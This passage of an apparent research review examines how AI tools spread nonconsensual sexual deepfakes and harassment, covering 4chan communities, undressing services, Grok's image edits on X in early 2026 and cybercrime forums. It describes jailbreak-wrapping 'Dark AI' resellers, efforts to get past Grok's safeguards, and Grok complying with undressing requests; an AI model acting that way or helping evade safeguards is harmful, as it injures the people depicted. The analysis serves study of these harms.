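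There have been school cases in 28 countries since 2023, so the abuse of classmates isn't specific to Korea either. The number of Korean schools involved in 2024 is unusual, but it could reflect closer investigation by journalists and activists as well as more abuse. Testing Cha and colleagues' explanation would require similar counts from countries where teenagers have the same apps but attitudes to women or police responses differ.

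## Open image models, undressing services and Grok

By 2025, people could make a sexual fake of someone without learning face-swapping or hiring an expert. They could run an open-weight image model on their own computer or upload a photograph to an undressing service. From late December 2025, they could also ask Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. People who run a model at home need far more from a community than people who use a website or a chatbot, so forums should matter most for home use.

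| | Model run at home | Undressing service | Grok on X, around New Year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Installing software, choosing model files and practising | Uploading a photograph | Writing a short request |
| Cost | A suitable graphics card or rented computing power, then very little per image | From about $0.06 an image | Nothing at first, then a subscription |
| Need for a community | High, for guides, files and troubleshooting | Low, mainly to find a service that works | Very low, because other users' requests were there to copy |
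| Who can see the result | Only the user, unless they share it | The user and possibly the operator | Anyone on X, including the target |

### Teachers, requesters and providers on 4chan

Members of the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied supply one another with everything a home user needs. The researchers used software to label each of the 282,154 comments by its writer's role, and a comment could have several labels. About 86 percent were at least partly conversation. Providers, who make the images, wrote 29 percent, and requesters wrote 3.5 percent. The figure for requesters is too low, since the same software separately marked 6.3 percent of comments as requests for images.

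Teachers wrote 3,659 comments, only 1.3 percent of the total. The number of teachers is unknown because nine in ten of their comments were anonymous. Two thirds of the comments that shared a file or guide got at least one response, compared with 42 percent of requests for images. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for things people need to make images themselves. In Akers's terms, members rewarded each other for teaching and learning more reliably than for asking someone else to do the work.

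A forum that discusses only actresses can still prepare its members to target classmates, because the methods taught for celebrities also work for other people. In November 2025, one member asked how to make sexual images of people they knew. Another replied that the celebrity guide would work, and claimed to have already made an add-on file for every girl they knew.

Providers are easier to observe on 4chan's board for adult requests, where Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos. Members call the providers "wizards", and some wizards open threads with a fixed menu of scenes and rules about whom they will depict. Some refuse celebrities. Others ask for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and favor requesters who reveal more. Attaching her name makes the image more dangerous to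 her, and providing these details involves the requester more deeply in the abuse, much as Soranet's entry requirement did.

The ten busiest of the board's 61 active providers posted about 14 percent of the fakes. Cui and colleagues conclude that a small core sustains the board. That may be true, but nearly four fifths of the fakes came from anonymous or less active posters. These could be many people making a few images each, or the same core posting anonymously, and it isn't possible to tell which from the board's data.

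Cui and colleagues also argue that providers create demand. The five threads with the most requests all belonged to active providers, and requests on the whole board peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. But a provider might choose to open threads on evenings when the board is busy anyway. A better test would measure requests on days when a regular provider is unexpectedly absent.

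Providers want recognition, and some also want customers. They post free work with their contact details and take paid orders in private. Seventeen of the 61 gave other members practical advice, even though this could hurt their own business. Perhaps they have more orders than they can handle, or they value the status they gain from teaching.

### Did the teachers make the difference?

Researchers cannot link most 4chan members' comments to one another, so Medeiros and colleagues looked at the 391 members who used a name. Of these, 172 posted AI-made images. The researchers saw no earlier activity in another role for 101 of them. The other 71 first took part in some other way, nearly always by chatting, and 40 of them (56 percent) exchanged comments with a teacher before becoming providers.

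Medeiros and colleagues describe teachers as bridges that help newcomers become providers, and they propose disrupting teachers to reduce the abuse. The 56 percent figure is weak support for this because it has no comparison group. To tell whether contact with a teacher made a difference, we would need to know how common it was among the 219 named members who never posted an image. The table shows the comparison using two invented figures for that group.

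| | If 123 of the 219 had met a teacher | If 44 of the 219 had met a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Members who had met a teacher | 163 | 84 |
| Share of them who became providers | 25% | 48% |
| Members who had not | 127 | 206 |
| Share of them who became providers | 24% | 15% |

Both columns are compatible with 40 out of 71. Members who had met a teacher would be just as likely as other members to become providers if the left column were true, and three times as likely if the right one were.

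Even the right-hand column would not settle the question, because active members meet more people of every kind. Teachers wrote 1.3 percent of the comments, so someone who exchanged replies with 63 randomly chosen comments would have a 56 percent chance of encountering at least one teacher. Few named members can have had that many exchanges, since they averaged about 11 comments each, excluding the ten with the most engagement. Chance probably doesn't account for all 40 contacts, but it could account for some, especially if the members who became providers were more active than the rest.

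Intention is a bigger problem, because a person who has decided to make images will go looking for help, as the newcomer of October 2025 did. Contact with a teacher would then be common among future providers even if all of them could have managed alone with a search engine. Removing the teachers would change little, even though the association would be real.

However, the study may understate how much members learn from one another. Someone who reads a guide without posting leaves no record of contact with its author. Some of the 31 new providers with no recorded contact may have learned entirely from guides that teachers posted.

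To study whether teaching people makes them more likely to become providers, researchers could compare named members of the thread who asked for a guide or file and received help with those who asked and were ignored. Most people who asked got no useful reply, and whether they did must have depended partly on who was online. Both groups wanted to learn, so a large difference in how many became providers would be much better evidence that teaching matters. Because the thread has so few named members, the comparison would need several years of data.

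### Are private people becoming the main targets?

Cui and colleagues report that 55.8 percent of the fakes on the request board showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. Of the requests, 75 percent were for fakes of people who were not celebrities. The researchers take these figures as evidence that the abuse has moved from public figures to people the requesters know.

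Much of the jump probably comes from studying a different kind of forum. MrDeepFakes, the main subject of earlier research, allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, and the people who made them chose what to upload. The request board has no such rule, and requesters supply the photographs. People also wanted fakes of former girlfriends and classmates in 2018, but a study of MrDeepFakes could hardly have measured that demand.

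The other 4chan study helps test whether better tools changed what everyone wanted, because its data end only two months before those of Cui and colleagues begin. Members had access to much the same technology, so if the tools had changed everyone's requests, that thread should have looked more like the request board. Instead, the software found 32 requests for a celebrity for every request for a private person. The contrast is less stark than it seems, because Medeiros and colleagues worked from text alone, and at least 11,400 of the 17,702 requests for images have neither label. A request with only a photograph and a few words would easily end up among these, and many such requests may be for private people.

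The 55.8 percent figure for private people is also somewhat uncertain. Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity and used Google's Gemini model to recognize them. Gemini classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. The researchers required a second check before it could label someone a celebrity, so most of the remaining errors may be minor celebrities it mistook for private people. If all of them were, the true share of private people would be about 44 percent, which is still very high but not a majority.

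Technology has almost certainly played a part as well. Making a convincing add-on file for a particular person takes around 20 photographs. Cui and colleagues found links to 864 such files for making sexual images, and nearly all the targets were female celebrities. Newer methods need only one photograph, which makes a private person as easy a target as an actress. The kind of model that members most often adapt to depict celebrities accounted for 36 percent of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18 percent of such images of other people. Private people also made up a larger share of the videos (60 percent) than of the images (53 percent), as one would expect if a single photograph is enough to start a video.

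Forecasts should therefore not treat the increase from 4.7 to 55.8 percent as a trend. A safer conclusion is that private people make up a large share of the targets where requesters can choose freely and need only one photograph. Measuring a trend would require comparing several years of posts from the same board, using the same definition of a celebrity.

### How undressing services turn customers into promoters

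Someone who wants a fake of a colleague can pay an undressing service instead of using 4chan's guides and wizards. Gibson and colleagues (2025) audited 20 such websites. According to the summary by Cui and colleagues, the customer uploads a photograph and clicks, and the site can remove the person's clothes or place them in a sexual position. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* adds that many of these sites target women. Prices start at around six cents an image, which even a teenager could afford.

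Customers typically buy credits and spend them on images, or earn extra credits by posting referral links that bring in new customers. Referrals let customers keep using the service without paying. They are also cheap advertising for the operator, because the images cost very little to generate and the operator awards credits only when a link brings in someone new.

The effect on growth depends on k, the average number of new customers each customer brings in, which nobody outside the companies knows. If k is below 1 and new customers recruit at the same rate, one customer won through ordinary advertising leads to 1/(1 − k) customers in total. That is 1.25 customers when k is 0.2 and 2 when k is 0.5. If k is above 1, the service would keep growing without other advertising until it ran out of people to recruit.

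The Reddit data give some idea of how the recruiting works. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 services in six communities devoted to sexual AI content. Of the 17,386 people who posted there, 1,543 mentioned a service, and 1,021 of these shared a referral link. Most promoted the services only occasionally. The average promoter posted links 2.4 times, and even the ten most active did so on fewer than 15 days. The ten busiest promoters wrote about 34 posts each but got only 21 replies between them, while the ten who drew the most replies had posted about three times each.

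Many of those replies came from other promoters. The ten referral-link posts with the most replies drew 2,091 in total, and about half of these contained a link to a service. People who want free credits gather wherever a link has already attracted readers, so they advertise largely to one another. This suggests that k is low in these communities, although a few links posted where nobody had heard of the services could recruit many more new users.

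Referral schemes also complicate the idea of learning from peers. A link posted by an ordinary user looks like a recommendation and would count as imitation in the Bass model. But the referral scheme gives the poster a reason to recommend the service whether or not it is good. Of those who mentioned services, 27 percent promoted more than one, some as many as 11. Customers who already know of several services can switch quickly if one disappears. When one did, and its users asked what had happened, someone answered with a referral link to another.

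X carries similar promotion. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post that invited readers to see a neighbor or "a girl you know" without clothes. Customers also find undressing tools through app stores. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, which found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, though, because most users may want the apps for other functions.

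The same paper cites a better measure of interest in the services themselves. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 services in September 2023. The six Reddit communities had fewer than 18,000 active members over more than five months in 2025. The periods and services differ, but the gap is too large for most visitors to have come from communities like these.

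People who use undressing services rarely discuss it on forums, so evidence about them comes from people who find out. In *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) collected 134 Reddit posts that described a specific case, nearly half of them by people who were neither victim nor perpetrator. These posters were often women who had discovered that a boyfriend was making such images. The victims were friends or acquaintances of the perpetrator in half of the accounts, strangers in 28 percent, and current or former partners in 19 percent. This fits the prediction that partners would make up a smaller share of people who make fakes than of people who use spyware. The support is weak, because the sample consists of people who wanted advice from strangers.

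Some perpetrators still learned from other people, in places unrelated to abuse. One man wrote that he had become addicted to making fakes of his female friends. Many commenters asked which tool he used, and some named apps and explained how to get the same results. Researchers who study only dedicated forums would miss exchanges like this, as would moderators who look only for links.

### When asking became publishing

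Grok has been part of X since December 2024, and users can prompt it in public threads, where it also replies. In December 2025 xAI added a feature that let users edit a photograph by describing the change they wanted. By the end of that month, many people were using it to undress women and children in photographs that others had posted.

Earlier methods involved four separate steps, as *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* explains. The user had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the fake in private, and distribute it somewhere else. On X, Grok was built into the platform, the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok's answer was a public post. A man could choose a target, request the image and publish it with a single reply to a woman's selfie.

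In Cornish's terms, most of the crime script had disappeared, and with it the gaps between steps that give people a chance to stop. Someone with a fake on his phone still has to decide to send it, and many never do. In one of Le and Döring's cases, a man who posted on Reddit about his guilt said he had neither kept nor shared the images. On X, users had no private stage in which to reconsider, and the target could see the result as soon as everyone else did.

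The requests were public too, so anyone reading a thread could see what another user had asked for, whether it had worked and how people reacted. Grok fit two of Rogers's criteria unusually well, since it was easy to try and its results were easy to see. The Guardian reported that, in a sample of about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, nearly three quarters were requests for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added without consent. Users also coached each other on how to word requests and suggested further changes. On Telegram, a group with thousands of members worked on getting past Grok's safeguards.

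The surge is consistent with both opportunity and peer influence. Use jumped enormously within days, as an opportunity theory predicts, and most users are very unlikely to have come from 4chan or Telegram. But they were also watching one another, and imitation would produce a fast rise too. The case shows that widespread abuse does not require an established abuse community, but not how many users would have tried the feature without seeing others do it first. A researcher with access to X's records could check whether first-time requesters had recently viewed someone else's request.

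### Three million images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 9. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that proportion gives 3.0 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. At that rate, Grok would have produced as many sexualized images in less than four hours as MrDeepFakes had videos after more than five years.

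The sample is large, so random error is small, about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children, about 23,000, is less precise because it comes from only about 100 images in the sample. Random error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualized" is a much bigger source of uncertainty. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the nonprofit did not examine the requests or the original photographs and did not determine whether anyone had consented, so some of the three million must be pictures people requested of themselves. The table compares this estimate with three other measurements, including those from Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* and from The New York Times (2026).

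| Source | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 9 | 20,000 images, sampled from 4.6 million | Sexualized images of adults or children | 65%, about 3.0 million |
| The New York Times | Nine days | About 4.4 million posts | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, about 1.8 million |
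| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | February 19 to March 27 | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | The user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complied | 3.05% |

The measurements from around New Year are reasonably consistent. The New York Times counted only women and used a conservative method, which helps explain its lower figure. By any of these estimates, there were well over a million sexualized images in less than two weeks. Even if only half of the 1.8 million images in the Times' estimate were made without consent, that would be 900,000.

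### After the restrictions

On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to make image requests to the Grok account. Free users could still reach the same model in other ways, including through Grok's own website and app. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, which left open what would happen elsewhere. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people after the change.

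The study in the last row of the table began five weeks later. After X refused them official access to data, its researchers repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies with ten accounts they had created for the study. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those conversations lowers the rate from 3.05 to 2.94 percent.

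The 65 percent and 3 percent figures can't be compared to show whether abuse fell. The nonprofit counted any sexualized picture, whereas the later study counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok had fulfilled. The later researchers say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell, because they lack comparable data from before the restrictions. The total number of abusive images on X probably fell, if only because fewer people could use the feature. Applying the later study's definition to images from December could show how the rate changed.

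The 3 percent figure may also be somewhat low. The images in another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, perhaps in some cases because X had removed them for breaking its rules. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the rate would be almost 6 percent. Neither figure includes private use of Grok or use of its app.

About 60 percent of the abusive conversations included a request to make clothing more revealing, 54 percent a request for a sexualized outfit, and 42 percent a request to remove clothing or show more of the body. Many combined several small changes that a filter might miss if it checks one sentence at a time, which may help explain why so many got through.

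About 81 percent of the people depicted appeared to be women, and the software's gender labels matched those of human reviewers almost every time. The software also classified 23 percent as private individuals, but it assigned people's public roles correctly only 52 percent of the time, so the 23 percent figure is too unreliable to compare with the 4chan request board.

The cases involved 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Most appeared only once. The 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth of all cases, an average of 34 each. A small group therefore did much of the harm here too, even though these users needed no special skill or provider. X had restricted the feature to subscribers by then, so it presumably had payment details for most of these users.

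The British regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on January 12, and it was still open in mid-October. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the three annual risk reports X had filed under European law did not assess Grok. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. In June 2026 another investigation found sexual deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

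It is harder to estimate how many people repeatedly used Grok for abuse than how many images it made. In the later study, 669 of the 839 users appeared only once, but the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some of these people will have made other requests that the sample missed. The estimates from around New Year count images rather than users, and three million images could have come from a million people who tried the feature a few times out of curiosity, or from far fewer who used it repeatedly.

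## Text, voice and bots in cybercrime and harassment communities

Grok showed how quickly an image tool can spread when using it takes no skill. The spread of AI-written text, cloned voices and automated accounts is harder to track, because recipients often can't tell whether a human or a machine produced a message. Cybercrime forums offer some of the best evidence, because their members discuss tools openly and some of their work, such as running fake accounts and deceiving people in private chats, resembles what harassers do.

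Hughes and colleagues found much curiosity about generative AI on these forums, but little sign that it had transformed cybercrime by the end of 2025. People who could already program benefited most, and members adopted it mainly for work they had already automated.

### Chatbots sold for crime

"Dark AI" is a loose name for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, and often as specially trained for crime. Many of these services just add a jailbreak to the customer's request, send both to a mainstream model, and return the answer under the seller's brand. Other sellers run an open-weight model that never had safeguards or has had them removed.

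*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied these products when they were new. It found 14 commercial services and 198 publicly available projects, which make up its often-cited total of 212 malicious AI services in 2023. To find the commercial services, the researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, and 25 of those listings advertised such a service.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 products, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for three others and received nothing. One of those three had taken in more than $28,000 in two months, so a Dark AI product's revenue is evidence of demand but not of use. Some products did work, and two were good at writing malicious code that ran and escaped detection. Sellers charged much less than the usual price of malware. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the models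 and their safeguards have changed a lot since 2023.

According to Hughes and colleagues, sellers advertised new Dark AI products on most of the major forums until late 2024. Buyers who reviewed them often complained that the products could not produce usable code without an expert's guidance. One much-publicized product soon left the market, and people who said they had developed it wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They blamed the press for making it look dangerous. Discussion of such products declined from early 2024 as forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. By the end of that year, they were complaining that a jailbreak rarely lasted more than a week.

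*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) draws on data from a company that monitors cybercrime. The data covers 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Fifty of the threads were about selling, requesting or reviewing AI products made for crime. Forum members complained about quality and worried that sellers were recording what customers typed. Many of the products resold access to a mainstream model, as in 2023.

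Fifty threads out of 163 need not contradict the decline that Hughes and colleagues describe. Dupont and colleagues studied only threads about AI, so their data can't show how common such threads were on the forums as a whole. In the much larger Cambridge collection, fewer than 25 threads at any one time mentioned the best-known Dark AI brand. In both studies, members mostly experimented with mainstream products.

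The smaller study is also weak evidence of adoption. Its 2,264 messages came from 1,661 contributors, or about 1.4 each. That is enough to learn what people discussed, but hardly anyone posted often enough to show repeated use of a tool.

### Who gained from AI

In one typical success story from 2024, a forum member had tried ten ready-made scripts for sorting email and couldn't get any to do what they needed. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Most such stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. For people who can program, a chatbot mainly replaces searching the web for an error message. A beginner can get the same code but can't tell which part is broken or what to ask for next.

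Members often ridiculed attempts to build criminal tools with AI. When one member posted instructions for disguising a known malicious program with a chatbot's help, another replied that a security analyst facing such work could go home after an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, though they acknowledge that the most successful users may have kept quiet.

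AI was more useful in low-paid schemes that depend on volume. Members used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots and carry on romance scams. They already had website templates, fake accounts and software to operate them, so they could easily add AI-generated text, though they still had to do a lot of editing by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reports that the offenders whose accounts the company closed added AI to what they were already doing "rather than building new workflows around AI".

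Forum discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suspect that members shared methods at first and had less to discuss once the methods worked. Discussion of Dark AI also declined, apparently because the products disappointed people. The two declines look alike, so anyone tracking adoption by counting mentions would have to read the posts to tell which one reflected success.

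Discussion of AI can also be concentrated in places where little of the crime happens. *All the Pieces Matter!* covers nine communities on a darknet forum up to January 2026, and 1,102 of their 373,024 posts and comments (0.3 percent) contained an AI-related term. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community and eight were in the bank fraud and money laundering communities combined.

Only 1 percent of posts and comments in the hacking community mentioned AI, so "saturates" is a strong word for the researchers to use in their conclusion about AI in the communities where members build up knowledge. The true share is probably higher, because their search terms did not include "AI" by itself. The near-absence of AI from the fraud and laundering communities is also hard to interpret, because someone who uses a chatbot to write to a bank may see no reason to mention it, whereas hackers like to talk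 about tools.

### Why newcomers preferred scripts and company

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners were using Dark AI successfully to learn or to build working tools, even though a chatbot would seem an ideal teacher for them, since it is always available and they can ask it simple questions without being mocked.

One reason is that beginners already had an easier option in the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. Sellers often give these scripts away once they become less effective, and other people have already tested them and can explain what to do if they fail. Code from a chatbot is new, so beginners have to test it themselves, which they can't do well.

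Another reason is that many newcomers want to belong to a group of hackers, and a chatbot cannot give them that. When chatbot-written posts began to flood the forums, one member objected that "forums are inherently human" and said they came for human interaction. Some forum owners added official chatbots to revive interest, but many members disliked these too. The long threads about Dark AI also gave newcomers a way to take part. They enjoyed imagining the future of hacking together, much as they enjoy buying trivial hacking kit, even if they never did anything with it. This fits Akers's emphasis on social rewards.

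Members who valued skill also worried about losing it. One who had used AI for simple, repetitive code decided that programmers needed to write such code themselves to stay in practice. Others replied that AI benefited people who already knew what they were doing, which let them use it while still believing that skill matters. According to Help Net Security, members in the study by Dupont and colleagues treated their chat histories as sensitive, because the company that runs a chatbot can store and read them.

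All of this evidence comes from people who chose to join a forum. Someone who learned everything from a chatbot would have little reason to join, so studies of forums will overestimate how much learners need other people. Forum members have complained of falling traffic, which they blame on Google's AI summaries, but some of the missing visitors may be learning from chatbots instead.

### What the Cambridge study shows about harassment

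In May 2026 the University of Edinburgh published a summary of the study. According to the summary, criminals used AI most successfully to hide patterns that defenders look for and to run "social media bots that conduct misogynistic harassment and make money from fraud". Readers will expect the paper to contain data on bots that harass women.

Hughes and colleagues discuss bots at length, but the bots they describe promote websites, attract followers, sell content or talk to the victims of romance scams. The only direct evidence of harassment in their results is one short paragraph and one advertisement from the second quarter of 2023. The seller offered to make "any girl nude" with an AI tool built with three partners, and charged $1 for one picture, $8 for ten, $40 for fifty and $75 for ninety.

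The advertisement is evidence that someone was selling synthetic intimate imagery on a cybercrime forum in 2023. Customers ordered pictures from a seller, not a bot. Hughes and colleagues introduce it as a sign of "automated" misogynist harassment, which may be why the university's summary mentions bots. They do not say how many similar advertisements they found, how many people bought pictures, or what the buyers did with them. Elsewhere they mention, also without giving numbers, that members shared ways of using AI text and images for fraud, harassment or making small amounts of money.

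They also argue that the existence and "apparent popularity" of such services suggest that safeguards were working, because people would not pay for something a mainstream product would make for free. The argument is plausible, but the advertisement is weak evidence for it. The advertisement contains no sales figures, and open-weight image models were already available in 2023, so customers may have been paying to avoid the trouble of running one. The later fall in prices, to about six cents a picture at some undressing services, also does not show by itself that safeguards had weakened.

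Hughes and colleagues recommend that governments and companies treat harassment as a more urgent problem than AI in traditional cybercrime. The events on X and the growth of undressing services support that recommendation much better than their own data do. They collected posts from forums about hacking, fraud, passive income and cheating in video games, where few people would discuss harassing a former partner.

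### Automated personas, cloned voices and forged evidence

A harasser who wants to impersonate someone or invent a witness needs believable messages, a believable voice and sometimes documents, just as a fraudster does. Fraud cases can therefore show what people have already done with AI, but not how many harassers have done it. AI is also likely to appear in fraud before it appears in harassment. In comments to Help Net Security, Dupont predicted that scammers would adopt AI sooner than malware writers, partly because scams pay well and partly because individuals have less protection than organizations. Harassment usually brings in no money, but its targets are just as poorly protected.

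AI companies can confirm from their records some uses that never appear on a forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, where automated replies and human staff continued the conversation. Staff handled the later stages, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments.

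In another scam, the operators posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud. They used OpenAI's models to make a fake bar association membership card and false registration records. A harasser could use a forged message or medical letter in the same way, for example in a custody dispute or a complaint to an employer.

The evidence on voice tools is weaker. Hughes and colleagues found much discussion of voice cloning but disagreement about how well it works. In early 2025, one forum member described selling content under a synthetic "model face", answering messages in a voice cloned in real time, and occasionally making live video calls with a deepfake. Dupont and colleagues found sellers promoting AI calling systems for fraud, as well as posts about software that suggests replies to a human caller during the conversation. Nobody has checked these claims, which come from people with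 something to sell.

The clearest case of organized harassment in these sources involves a person associated with Chinese law enforcement rather than a forum. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to this person, who had been using it to edit status reports on campaigns against dissidents and other critics. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. The tactics included publishing dissidents' personal details, impersonating them, frightening their families and filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended.

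OpenAI's investigators compared the reports with what they could find online. The table separates evidence that something happened from evidence that AI played a part in it.

| Activity | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot posing as a receptionist in a romance scam | OpenAI saw the operation's activity on its own systems | Confirmed |
| Fake bar membership card and lawyers' records | OpenAI's models produced them | Confirmed |
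| Spreading a false report that a dissident had died, with an obituary and gravestone photos, in 2023 | Voice of America reported it at the time, and OpenAI found a matching account | None |
| Dozens of fake accounts imitating a dissident | OpenAI found matching accounts on two platforms | None |
| False complaints about dissidents' posts, backed by AI-made "screenshots" | The user's own description | The user's own description |
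| Selling content with a cloned voice and live deepfakes | A forum member's own description | The same description |

In the Chinese case, the only use of ChatGPT that OpenAI confirmed was office work. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, but the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own computers. OpenAI can't see what those models produced, so AI's role may have been much larger.

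The reports may exaggerate, because officials have an incentive to tell their superiors that a campaign is going well. The posts that OpenAI matched to the campaign against Takaichi attracted almost no attention, and some videos had fewer than ten views. A small audience limits propaganda much more than it limits harassment. The user claimed that one pro-Taiwan account had received hostile comments from more than 50 fake accounts, along with terrorist images in private messages. If that is true, the account's owner could have suffered badly even if nobody else saw any of it.

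Unlike forum members, the staff of such an operation are paid and follow a written list of tactics, so they don't depend on strangers for approval or advice. Hundreds of employees can also run fake accounts by hand, which a lone stalker can't do, so automation could make a bigger difference to a stalker than to the state.

Cybercrime forums are a poor source of evidence on some of the most serious offences, such as threats in a cloned voice, hoax emergency calls, and groups coercing children into harming themselves. The people responsible may have no connection with these forums, and the best records are likely to be emergency-call recordings, seized phones and court files. The lack of such cases in the forum studies therefore does not show that they are rare.

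### What changed in 2026

The main Cambridge data end on December 10, 2025, just before AI coding tools improved and became much more popular. Hughes and colleagues later added posts up to July 10, 2026, and found that forum members began adopting Anthropic's Claude for programming on a large scale in January, as legitimate software companies did. But members still used it mostly for ordinary programming connected with illegal businesses, and many beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. The finding that AI mainly helps people who already have skills therefore still held in mid-2026, though the newer sample is less representative.

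The new tools didn't make most members rich either. Many announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work were falling because everyone else had the same tools.

A market for AI-related goods was also growing. Members traded sets of instructions for AI tools, and services that remove the watermarks AI companies add to pictures. Hughes and colleagues had treated the lack of such a market as a sign that AI was of little use to criminals, so by that test it had become more useful by mid-2026. But much of the trade was fraudulent, and sellers offered access to Claude that they didn't have. The number of advertisements will therefore overstate real use, as it did for Dark AI in 2023.

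AI agents could matter more for harassment than any other development because they can keep working without supervision. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal businesses before 2026. In 2026 they found some, mostly about tedious administration and controlling bots. Community members also talked more about banks of mobile phones that make automated accounts look like real people. The researchers give no example of anyone using an agent to target a particular victim.

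That is only slightly reassuring, since such a person would probably keep quiet about it. Models have also improved since July 2026, and better ones could help beginners fix the errors they couldn't fix themselves.

Even if beginners continue to struggle with code, the finding may not apply to harassment. A beginner can't see why a program doesn't run, but judging whether a message will frighten or deceive someone takes no technical skill. A man who lived with his victim for years can tell whether a message sounds like her sister. He also needs only a few messages, so he may never hit the usage limits or problems of scale that forum members complain about.

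## Forecasting uptake for targeted harassment

Forecasts about crime in general can mislead anyone preparing to counter targeted harassment, because a stalker gains little from the scale that AI offers a fraudster. People have made forecasts about criminal uses of AI since at least 2019, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2019, 31 people from universities, police, government and companies met for two days to rate possible AI crimes by harm, profit, feasibility and difficulty of prevention, looking up to 15 years ahead. They ranked audio and video impersonation highest, and fraudsters have since used it many times. They put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group. The organizers explained that stalking can do extreme damage but offers no real scope for operating at scale, because it targets one person at a time.

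That reasoning measures scale by how many victims one offender can reach and leaves out how many people might become offenders. If 100,000 people each make a fake of a different classmate, there are 100,000 victims, even though each offender targeted only one person. The list also had no separate entry for sexual fakes. Reddit had banned r/deepfakes a year earlier, and DeepNude became famous four months later. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a literature review from the same year, concentrated on AI as "a reservoir of autonomous smart agency". Harassment by autonomous software is still the least documented of these threats, while simple picture editing has become common.

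The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, first issued in October 2023, is easier to check because it has a scale that converts words such as "likely" into percentages.

| Expectation for the period to 2025 | Stated likelihood | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals adopt generative AI at the same pace as the public, with some early adopters | Highly likely (80–90%) | Nobody has measured this. Uptake on cybercrime forums was patchy, but ordinary users misused Grok within days |
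| Less skilled people manage attacks that used to be beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | True of sexual images, but beginners on cybercrime forums still struggled with code |
| Scams, impersonation and voice cloning become more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Reported incidents rose, but Bengio and colleagues found too little data to say how much AI had added |
| Criminals are less likely to succeed in making new kinds of malware | No figure | Apparently right for forum members, among whom Hughes and colleagues found no credible success |

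The expectation about malware was the most specific of the four and is the easiest to judge. The expectation that "criminals" would adopt "generative AI" covers so many people and acts that almost any outcome would fit. The main digital risks the government named included sexual images of children but not sexual fakes of adults or stalking.

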